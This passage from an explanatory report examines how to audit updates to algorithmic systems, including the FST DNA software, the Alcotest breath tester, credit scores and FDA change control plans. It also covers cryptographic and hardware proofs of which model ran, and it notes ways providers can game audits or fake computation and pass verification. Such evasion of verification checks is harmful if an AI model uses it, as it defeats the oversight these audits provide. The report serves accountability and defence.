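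The rewritten program no longer always used all 15 loci. Buckleton and Curran (2020) describe the new rule in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*. For each locus, FST adds up the population frequencies of the variants in the mixture, and it ignores the locus if the total exceeds 97% in any of four ethnic groups. The program could produce meaningless totals above 100%, partly because it assumed a minimum frequency for rare variants. According to Matthews and colleagues, the laboratory dealt with this error by dropping any locus whose total came close to 100%. The laboratory did not disclose in its reports when it had dropped a locus.

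Such a locus provides little evidence about most people, because almost anyone's variants would fit the mixture. But it can matter a lot to some defendants. Suppose the other 14 ratios multiply to 400, and the defendant has a variant at the last locus that the laboratory did not find in the mixture. This would be surprising if he had contributed, so the ratio there might be 0.1. The full result is then 40, or "moderate" support. If FST drops the locus, the result is 400, or "strong" support. For a defendant whose variants all appear in the mixture, the ratio might be 1.2, and dropping the locus would help him slightly.

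### Twelve test samples

The laboratory did a "performance check" on the new version instead of repeating its full study. *Quantifying the impact of post-validation modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory compared the old and new results for twelve samples. The new version dropped a locus in two of them. In 2013 the laboratory added four more samples to the check, none of which triggered the rule.

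The laboratory decided for itself that the update was minor and did not tell the Commission. In a 2017 affidavit, one of its managers said that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need to go back for approval.

For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code or run the program, even under a protective order. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to hand over the code in Kevin Johnson's gun possession case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function in the code and showed that it could discard evidence that helped a defendant.

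Matthews, Adams and colleagues later measured the function's effect. The laboratory has never released the original version, so they ran the released one with the function switched on and off. This comparison would miss any other changes the laboratory may have made in 2011. The function dropped data from 104 of the laboratory's own 439 mixtures, or 24%.

They first compared all the mixtures with their actual contributors. The function changed the verbal category in 36 of 1,245 comparisons (2.9%), and three results that had correctly pointed towards a contributor now pointed away. At that 2.9% rate, a check of twelve such comparisons would have had about a 30% chance of including a changed category.

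Matthews and colleagues then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, in 28,000 comparisons. The function turned a correct exclusion into a false match in five comparisons and did the reverse in four. One more result was inconclusive in one version and a false match in the other. The paper's tables give 23 false matches both with and without the function, so it changed who was falsely matched but not the total. They report that the function tended to raise the ratios of innocent people and lower those of real contributors, which makes sense for a rule that discards information.

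*Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* (2020), which used a near copy of FST and simulated mixtures of three people, also found that dropping a locus could favour either side. On average, dropping a locus with six visible variants favoured the defendant, while dropping one with five favoured the prosecution. Dropping a locus was more likely to disadvantage people with common variants.

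These effects are modest, though they have sometimes been exaggerated. New York State's DNA Subcommittee found no merit in the complaints about the laboratory's science, the state's Inspector General declined to investigate, and most New York judges continued to admit FST results. The laboratory switched to a commercial program, STRmix, on 1 January 2017, months before the public saw the findings, and says it did so to keep up with FBI standards. Yet in a 2021 ruling on another program, a New Jersey appeals court wrote that the code review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated".

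Unlike some other judges, Mark Dwyer excluded FST results in *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (2019) because scientists had not generally accepted the method. He thought secrecy was part of the reason, since scientists could hardly endorse a program they could not study. The case of one of the three defendants also shows how much a change of software can matter. FST had given a likelihood ratio of 52.4 million on the assumption that three people had touched a gun. When the laboratory reanalysed the mixture with STRmix, it concluded that four people had touched the gun, and by Dwyer's account its new software could not calculate a ratio for four people.

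### Testing or reading the code

Stephanie Davis Elson, a New Jersey prosecutor, argues instead in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration* (2021) that experts find faults like FST's by testing programs rather than reading their code. She quotes a 2020 article by forensic software developers who knew of no documented case in which code review had uncovered an error. They say that testing revealed FST's function and the code then confirmed it. She also quotes an international commission of forensic geneticists, who think that a rigorous validation study should reveal any coding errors and that courts gain little from source code.

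By contrast, computer scientists who testify for defendants wrote in a declaration for a federal case that flaws in FST, STRmix and breath testers often went unnoticed until a court had the code reviewed (Heimdahl and Matthews (2020)). Accounts also differ on how errors in STRmix were found. The New Jersey appeal court wrote that analysts found errors in 2015 after STRmix's makers had to reveal the code. Elson's developers say that testing exposed every such error they have found in STRmix. STRmix's makers also published a correction of what they regard as false statements in the briefs for the New Jersey case (STRmix (2021)).

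Both sides have an interest in the answer, but their accounts of FST are compatible. A tester who knows the published method can calculate all 15 ratios herself, multiply them and see that the program's result is different, but she needs the code to find out why. She can make that comparison only if she can run the program, which the New York laboratory also refused to allow. Elson's evidence is therefore a good reason to give outsiders a working copy, but it does little to justify secrecy.

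The commission's advice also assumes that the program in use is the one the study tested. FST's makers carried out a large validation study but then added a function that no study of the earlier version could have revealed.

### The third breath sample

A program can also have a fault in code that seldom runs. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether courts could trust the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that police used on suspected drunk drivers. It ordered the manufacturer, Draeger, to disclose the source code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors.

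The Alcotest normally measures two breath samples and takes a third if the first two disagree too much. One error, a buffer overflow, could make the final reading wrong, but only in these three-sample tests. A buffer overflow happens when a program tries to store more data than it has set aside room for. Police could have tested thousands of drivers whose first two samples agreed without triggering the error.

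The court still accepted the machine as generally reliable, on the condition that the state have the software corrected and police recalibrate the machines every six months. But five years later New Jersey was still using the old version, and in 2013 the court declined to force the change because the state was planning to retire the machines.

### What a protective order allows

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey appeal court relied on *Chun* when it ordered access to a third DNA program, TrueAllele. Prosecutors had used the program to link a murder defendant to a revolver and a ski mask, after ordinary analysis of the samples from the gun had failed. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, considers the code a trade secret.

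According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), the company that makes TrueAllele offered to let a defence expert look at the program's code, but he could take only handwritten notes and could not run it. The code has 170,000 lines, so reading it once at ten lines a minute would take him seven working weeks. Matthews (2022) advises defence lawyers to ask for a searchable copy, the developers' tools, and a debugger, which runs a program one step at a time. An expert with a debugger can see which parts of the code handled the evidence in a particular case.

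The court ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence the code, the records of testing and design, the bug reports and the change logs, all under a protective order. The change logs may be the most useful of these for auditing updates. An expert who reads only the current code can find an odd rule in it, as Adams did, but may not be able to tell when the rule appeared or which defendants it affected.

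To get this access, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. Judges must consider whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, and how well an order can protect the company's property. The ruling covers novel DNA software at hearings on whether its results are reliable enough to use. Elson lists courts in seven other states that accepted TrueAllele without disclosure of its code, usually because studies had already shown that it worked.

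The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes an estimate that software has six flaws per 1,000 lines on average, which would mean about a thousand in TrueAllele. Most would probably never affect a result. But a defendant needs to know which flaws, if any, affected his result, and he can't learn that from the total.

In the FST case, a protective order kept a finding from other defendants for 15 months. Judge Caproni issued the order in July 2016, barring Johnson's lawyers and experts from sharing what they had learned from the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that she lifted it in October 2017, after ProPublica asked her to. Until then, Adams could not tell other defendants what he had found, although FST might have dropped data in their cases too. The laboratory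 did not oppose the release, and said that the blacked-out passages had made misunderstandings of its code worse.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors deep access to AI systems without letting the model leak. An auditor could work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, or develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one. Financial auditors see clients' secrets under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues also point out that a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a bigger risk than auditors.

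### Source code without the parameters

Reading the code worked for FST and the Alcotest because programmers had written the rules. Anyone who reads the passage of FST's code that contains the number 0.97 can predict when the program will drop a locus. In a learned model, the rules are mostly in the parameters rather than the code.

The two versions of the credit score from the section on secrecy show the difference. The source code for both could be a single line:

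score = *c* + *a* × missed payments + *b* × applications

Retraining changed *a* from 20 to 10 and *b* from 5 to 20, and left *c* at 10. The provider stores these numbers in a separate file, so an expert who compared the old and new source code would find no difference, even though the update reversed the decision for some applicants.

With only two weights, she could ask for the file and read it. For a score with 2,000 decision trees, she could read every number and still not know who would do worse. She would have to use her white-box access to run the model, much as she would with queries, but she could run it as often as she liked and be certain that nobody was altering the answers.

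In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code for checking an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is often true for a learned model, but only because source code is a weak alternative. An auditor who can run both the old and the new parameters on the same people is much better off than one who can only query the new version.

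Source code is still useful for the parts of a system that people write by hand. It shows whether the software treats a missing income as zero or as the average, and how it adds up debts. The training code shows what the model learned to predict and which past loans the provider left out of the training data. An update to any of these can do as much harm as retraining.

### The least access that would reveal each fault

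The table assumes that the records are complete and have not been falsified. Where it says "old version", an auditor can sometimes use the old version's scores for the same people instead.

| Fault after an update | Least access that would reveal it | Why less is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many decisions flip although accuracy stays the same | Queries with the same cases before and after | Overall accuracy does not change |
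| The software departs from its published method (FST) | Queries and the published method | Without the method, she has nothing to compare the results with |
| The provider tested the update on too few cases (FST) | Test records | The results of queries do not show what the provider checked |
| The lender moves its cut-off | Decision logs with scores | The model returns the same scores as before |
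| The credit bureau redefines an input | Decision logs with the inputs the model received | In a query, the auditor supplies the inputs herself |
| Staff trust the score in the wrong cases | Decision logs with staff overrides and outcomes | The fault is in how people use the score |
| One group gets more wrong results although average accuracy improves | Old version, and logs with outcomes and group membership | Without the old version, a change in the applicants could look the same |
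| A new input pushes down people who lack it, such as patients without laboratory results | Old version, and logs that show which inputs were missing | Comparisons by race or sex can miss the group |
| The model learns from its own past rejections | Training data, or a full description of where they came from | Logs show which outcomes are missing, but not whether the provider trained on the rest |
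| An error affects only a rare situation (the Alcotest's third sample) | Source code, unless a tester happens to try that situation | Ordinary tests may never run that part of the program |

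## Proving which version was used without publishing it

An auditor who asks for an earlier version of a model can read every parameter in the file the provider sends and still not know whether that file is the one that scored applicants last March. Cryptographic methods can settle this, and some work without anyone outside the company seeing the model.

### A fingerprint lodged in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to rebuild a file from its SHA-256 fingerprint or to make two files that share one.

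A very small model needs extra protection because a rival might guess it. Version 1 of the credit score in the section on secrecy had three secret numbers: 10, 20 and 5. If each could be any whole number from 0 to 100, there would be about a million possible models, and a laptop could hash them all within seconds to find the match. The provider therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret too. The resulting hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, hides the model and stops the provider from later producing a different model that matches the hash.

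Suppose a regulator keeps a register of these commitments:

| Lodged | Version | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | 1 | 9f3c… |
| 1 June | 2 | 41ab… |

On 10 March the lender rejects an applicant who has one missed payment and two recent applications for credit. Its log records her score as 60%. She complains in September, and the provider gives the regulator's expert the file and the random number for version 1. The expert hashes them together and gets 9f3c…, so this is the file the provider lodged in January. The expert then calculates the applicant's score under version 1, which is 10 + 20 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 40%. This is below the 50% cut-off, so the lender would have accepted her using version 1. Version 2 gives 10 + 10 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 60%, which matches the log. Unless the log is wrong, the provider seems to have switched to version 2 almost three months before lodging it.

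Without the register, the provider could have claimed that version 2 was already official in March, and the calculation would have supported the claim. The regulator has to supply the dates, since a provider could backdate its own. If each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter an old one undetected, because every later entry would stop matching.

The provider should lodge a fingerprint (hash) of everything it controls that can change a score, including the code that prepares the inputs and the value that replaces a missing income. A hash of the parameters alone would not reveal changes to these. Saving the same parameters in another format also changes the hash, so a different hash does not always mean a different model. The provider has to keep the old files, because a hash cannot settle a dispute if the model has been deleted.

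### What the fingerprint leaves open

A lodged fingerprint does not prove that the lodged model produced a particular decision. An applicant with three missed payments and two applications scores 80% under both versions, so an auditor cannot tell from her score which one the lender used. The provider might also have run a third model that it never lodged. If the log records only "rejected", many models could have produced that result.

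An expert can narrow this gap by rerunning a thousand logged applications through the lodged model. If the provider had used an unlodged model, it would go undetected only if it had given the same score as the lodged one every time. For an ordinary credit score, this check may be all a regulator needs. But it works only if the log is accurate and the provider lets the expert run the model.

The provider can make the log harder to rewrite by digitally signing a record of each decision when it is made. The record contains the commitment, a hash of the inputs, the score and the time, which makes it a stricter form of the version stamp that Facchini proposed. If the applicant keeps a copy, the provider cannot later claim that a different version scored her. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this receipt comes from the party under suspicion. He is right that the signature only stops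 the provider from changing the record later, and the record may have been false when it was signed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that the model behind commitment 9f3c… gives 40% for certain inputs without revealing anything else about the model. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing verification.

The provider writes out the whole calculation as a grid of numbers that must satisfy fixed equations, for example that one cell is the product of two others. It turns the grid into polynomials and commits to them. The checker then tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if there are two billion points to choose from, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing one test. Real systems make that chance far smaller. They also mix in random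 numbers to hide the model, and usually take the test points from a hash of the provider's own commitments, so that anyone can check the proof later without contacting the provider.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system for auditing image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The provider commits to its training data and model, and proves that the model was trained on those data. An auditor can then submit any function of the data and model, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. Checking whether a film recommender had pushed an item down the rankings cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision. An audit of demographic disparity on about a thousand images cost $108. The most expensive audit, which compared two training runs of the recommender, cost $8,456.

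Since the function can be anything, an auditor could use ZKAudit to run two committed versions on the same applicants and return only the number of changed decisions in each group. This would give her the comparison she needs after an update without showing her either model, though ZKAudit does reveal a model's architecture (its general structure). Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did not try this, but it requires only running the models, which is easier to prove than training them.

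*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate. The certificate states a distance ε and guarantees that the decision would have been the same whatever her race or sex, even if her other details had differed by up to ε. On a German credit dataset, a certificate for a small neural network took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. All certificates refer to one commitment, so the lender cannot secretly use a harsher model for some customers. But a low ε is poor evidence of bias. An applicant who scores 49% is so close to the cut-off that a slightly lower income would change the decision, even under a model that ignores sex. The certificate also does not measure gaps in error rates between groups.

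### Larger models

*FairZK* (2025) calculates limits on a model's unfairness from its parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running it on a test dataset. This let it cover a model with 47 million parameters, far more than most credit scores have. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which is closer to the lender's situation, describes a way to prove aggregate fair-lending figures. It uses records of 409,905 US mortgage decisions from 2022 and a logistic regression with only four inputs.

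Proving a run of a language model, which some hiring tools use, takes much more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at more than six minutes to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, but it allows checks only on the values along one path through the network and must reveal the weights on that path.

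The largest model used in such proofs so far is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Anthropic presented FlashProve, which it tested on this model, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip when it proves many requests together. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, cite 58.8 seconds for a single token after a long prompt. Their own method is much faster but requires public weights. The server does the large matrix multiplications, and the user's computer checks the results and does the remaining steps. A laptop can get checked answers from the same model at 7 to 15 tokens a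 second, with almost no extra work for the server.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from November 2026, which produces proofs for longer texts but does not hide the model. Its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so it is meant for models with published weights.

| Source | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
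| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | Image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds | Yes |
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness certificate for one applicant | Small neural network | 70 seconds | Yes |
| *FairZK* | Fairness of the whole model | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | Yes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | One run of a language model | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes |
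| Merbaum and colleagues, on FlashProve | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 400 billion parameters | 59 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg | 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | 93 seconds | No |

The times come from different hardware and cover different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to training language models with up to 13 billion parameters, which could one day help verify a retraining. Its largest model took 131 seconds for a single 512-token challenge, not a whole training run.

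Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the model takes 39 minutes and is done once. Each 1,024-token request then needs a proof of about 19 MB, which an ordinary processor can check in about 20 seconds. Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Anthropic used a proof assistant to verify the protocol mathematically, but warns that the program people run may not match the protocol exactly.

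Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text. That might suit a hiring tool that answers only "yes" or "no", but it would not cover a written assessment. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks a whole reply by a looser standard. Both Solberg's system and FlashProve replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which sometimes changes the answer. In tests on Wikipedia text, FlashProve's most probable token differed from the original model's at 7% to 9% of positions, and Solberg's at 14%. A provider that wants to prove every decision therefore must use the whole-number version to make them, and an auditor should test that version.

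A regulator could keep costs down by asking for proofs of a random sample of decisions. At FlashProve's rates, proving 1% of decisions would nearly double the computing bill. If a vendor had used the wrong model for 5% of 10,000 decisions, a sample of 100 would include at least one of the wrong-model decisions 99.4% of the time. The vendor has to commit to all its decisions before it learns which ones the regulator will pick.

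Song's method checks a sample of the calculation behind each reply as the server ran it, allowing for rounding. The default settings would let a provider fake just under half the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways to save money, such as substituting a smaller model, affect much more than half. His full proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

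### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware is much cheaper, but it requires trusting a chip. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is inside. The chip hashes the program and model that the provider loads, and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. The program can then sign each score with its own key, which the chip's signed statement identifies as belonging to that program. An auditor checks the signatures and compares the model's hash with the one in the register.

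*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this method for the audit itself. The auditor and the provider load the test data, the audit code and the model into the protected area, and the signed result goes into a public registry. Users can later check that they are dealing with the model that passed. A prototype ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends the idea to individual decisions, which a rejected applicant or an appeals board could verify. According to that paper, from April 2026, zero-knowledge proofs were still computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve made them feasible seven months later, though few vendors would pay to use it for every decision.

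By comparison, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero for larger models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

The method's weak point is physical access to the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is especially important in an audit, because the provider being audited may own the machine. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine ran. The method is safer if the provider rents the machine from a cloud company and has no physical access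 to it, though the auditor then has to trust the cloud company.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, proofs of a sample for a constant stream of decisions, and secure hardware where everyone involved trusts it. Because the lender's model is small, proofs may be practical even for routine decisions.

### What no proof supplies

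A provider can pass a badly designed test with a valid proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines a provider that knows the audit data in advance and chooses its training data accordingly. One of the resulting models was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is for the auditor to use test data independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the provider should commit to the model before seeing the test data. Every update then needs new test data, because the provider has seen the old set.

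A proof also cannot show that the inputs are true. It would have confirmed that Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score followed from his questionnaire, even though one of the answers was wrong. But he also lacked a reliable statement of what his score would have been with that answer corrected, and a proof could have given him one without the provider having to disclose the weights.

A new fingerprint shows that the provider changed something, but not why, so an auditor still needs the changelog and test results. Proofs about the model also don't cover what happens after it returns a score, such as a loan officer overruling that score.

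### How regulators check slot machines

Gambling regulators have long used software fingerprints. When Washington State approves a game, its regulator records the software's fingerprints, and inspectors can check the software that casinos receive against them (Washington State Gambling Commission, *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads*). Ontario's rules for centrally run games, in AGCO's *Part E*, require a check before each start, at regular intervals and whenever the regulator asks. Under South Dakota's *S.D. Admin. R. 20:18:17:02*, a slot machine that fails its check must log the error and lock itself until someone fixes the problem.

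The testing laboratory GLI (2023) calls these checks cumbersome and time-consuming, especially across many machines. Letting a machine calculate its own fingerprint is quicker, but a tampered machine could display the approved fingerprint. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Program Storage Device Verification* therefore combines the machine's own report with a separate device that reads the storage chips directly. An inspector cannot attach such a device to a distant server running a credit model, so the nearest equivalent is secure hardware.

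Washington's approval fingerprints use two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. For each, researchers have created two different files with the same fingerprint, which could let a dishonest manufacturer get one file approved and install the other. A new register of models should use SHA-256 or something equally strong.

A gambling inspector can also conclude more from a matching fingerprint than a lending regulator could. A slot machine's odds depend on its software and settings, so they stay the same as long as the approved software and settings are unchanged. But a credit model can become less accurate as the applicants change, even if its fingerprint stays the same.

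South Dakota's automatic lock would be easy to copy. The lender's software could reject any score whose signed record has a commitment not in the register. Provided the record was truthful, an unlodged update would then stop the lending before the update affected an applicant.

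## Approving changes before they are made

A register of fingerprints can stop a lender's software from running a model that the provider never lodged, but it does not show whether the new model is any good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks this for medical AI before a product goes on sale. Since 2023 it has also approved some later changes in advance, through change control plans that specify which changes a manufacturer may make and how it must test each one.

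### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA used to authorise only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same until the manufacturer gets permission to change them. This suits a drug or a hip implant, which its maker seldom changes, but a software company can retrain a model every month.

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019), Babic and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version of an algorithm it has evaluated, or also let the algorithm go on learning. They called this the update problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) points out that allowing learning may expose patients to risks that develop only after approval. But a locked model can become less accurate as patients change, and locking it gives up much of the benefit of machine learning. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on continuously monitoring the risks rather than on planning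 future changes to the algorithm.

FDA has put more weight on planning changes in advance, an approach it proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Changes to a device on the market generally require a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but the 2022 law waives this for changes that follow an authorised plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) gives the details. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts to a plan. The guidance is not binding, and officials stressed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that plans are optional.

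### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA recommends keeping the list short. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device and whether a person or the software will put each change into effect. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that the manufacturer limit what they can alter. The manufacturer should also say whether every customer will get the same change. If the manufacturer adapts the model to each hospital, an audit at one hospital may not apply to another that bought the same product.

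The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with the original and the previous one.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how one change might affect another and the combined effect of all the changes.

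Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can test a planned change, judge whether it meets the plan's criteria, record the results in its own files and release the update. FDA does not see the results first. If the manufacturer later applies for a different change, it has to summarise the earlier ones, but FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

A manufacturer whose new version fails must record the failure and not release that version. The exception, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*, is that the manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong test file. But a bad version with a 5% chance of passing one test by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests, so a plan should specify who decides that a failure does not count.

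### A patient monitor

In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real episodes of instability that trigger an alarm) must stay within a fixed margin of the original version's.

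FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained version detects 89%. It catches 2% of episodes that the original missed and misses 3% that the original caught. Whether it passes depends on the size of the test:

| Episodes in the test | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | −1 point | −3.2 to +1.2 | Fails, because a loss of more than 3 points is still plausible |
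| 1,000 | −1 point | −2.4 to +0.4 | Passes |

If it passes and the false alarms have fallen, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without asking FDA.

In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A plan cannot change what a device is for, and generally cannot change which patients or conditions it covers.

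The guidance's other examples set similar limits. Under its plan, a company whose software examines photographs of skin lesions can add two more smartphones if their cameras meet the specification, but it cannot switch to heat-sensing cameras or offer patients a version authorised for doctors. A planned change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In one example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so it must apply again. A company that releases such a change without permission risks having its product seized.

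### What users and the public can see

FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data the manufacturer used. An appendix lists questions for manufacturers to consider, such as whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can restore the previous version. Another is whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and tell people if their results differ in a way that matters. Rerunning the data would reveal changed decisions that a comparison of average accuracy misses, but the guidance does not require it.

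The public gets a summary of the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will hear about updates. The manufacturer can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A list of changes was reported for 90% of these plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. These figures measure whether each element was present, but not whether it was specific enough for an outsider to check.

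Most of the plans are for radiology devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documents of 34 devices on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or gave the amount of drift that would lead the manufacturer to retrain. FDA may have seen this information in the full plans, but a hospital choosing between two products could not see it.

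Even the number of plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, 15 of them in radiology. The radiology review found 34 plans up to April 2026, of which 22 dated from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other periods, fewer than the 15 counted for 2024 alone, so the two counts cannot both be right unless they define a plan or a device differently. FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for nine of the 34, which the reviewers had to resolve by hand. Following a device from one version to the next is also difficult. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that the same developer's company and product names often vary between FDA approvals, which makes the approvals hard to link automatically.

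### An update to Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 alone when this information is missing. The researchers, who include IMVARIA staff, call the full design and training procedure proprietary.

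They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of them (a sensitivity of 41.0%) and version 2 detected 37 (44.6%). Version 1 correctly cleared 86.6% of the patients without the disease, and version 2 cleared 88.0%. These improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 points. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 easily met that requirement for sensitivity.

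Ten points is a generous margin for a device that detects 41% of cases, because a device that lost ten points would miss a quarter of the patients it now finds. But the plan also required version 2 to meet the original's minimum standards, including a sensitivity significantly above 30%. If the company applies that test to the same 83 patients at the usual 5% level, a new version must detect about 33 of them, only one fewer than version 1 did. The fixed minimum therefore protects patients much better than the margin does.

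### How small losses add up

An approval test needs a margin for how much worse a new version may be, because no finite test can prove that it is exactly as good as the old one. But losses within the margin can add up over repeated updates. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90%, and FDA lets its maker release any version that is at most 1 point worse than the last. Ten updates that each lose 1 point would all pass, and sensitivity would fall to 80%.

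Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline in quality that can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software, because a company can change it so quickly and easily. A company could cause this decline without intending any harm, for example by using fewer inputs to make the device cheaper or by repeatedly fitting its model too closely to the training data.

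The rule's effect depends heavily on what it compares each version with. The table shows the lowest sensitivity a device could have after ten updates if it starts at 90%, the margin is 1 point and the tests are error-free. In the last column, the first update raises sensitivity to 95% and the other nine lower it as much as the rule allows.

| Each new version must be at most 1 point worse than | All ten updates lose as much as allowed | First update reaches 95%, then losses |
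| --- | --- | --- |
| The last version | 80% | 86% |
| The original | 89% | 89% |
| Both the original and the last version | 89% | 89% |
| Every version approved so far | 89% | 94% |

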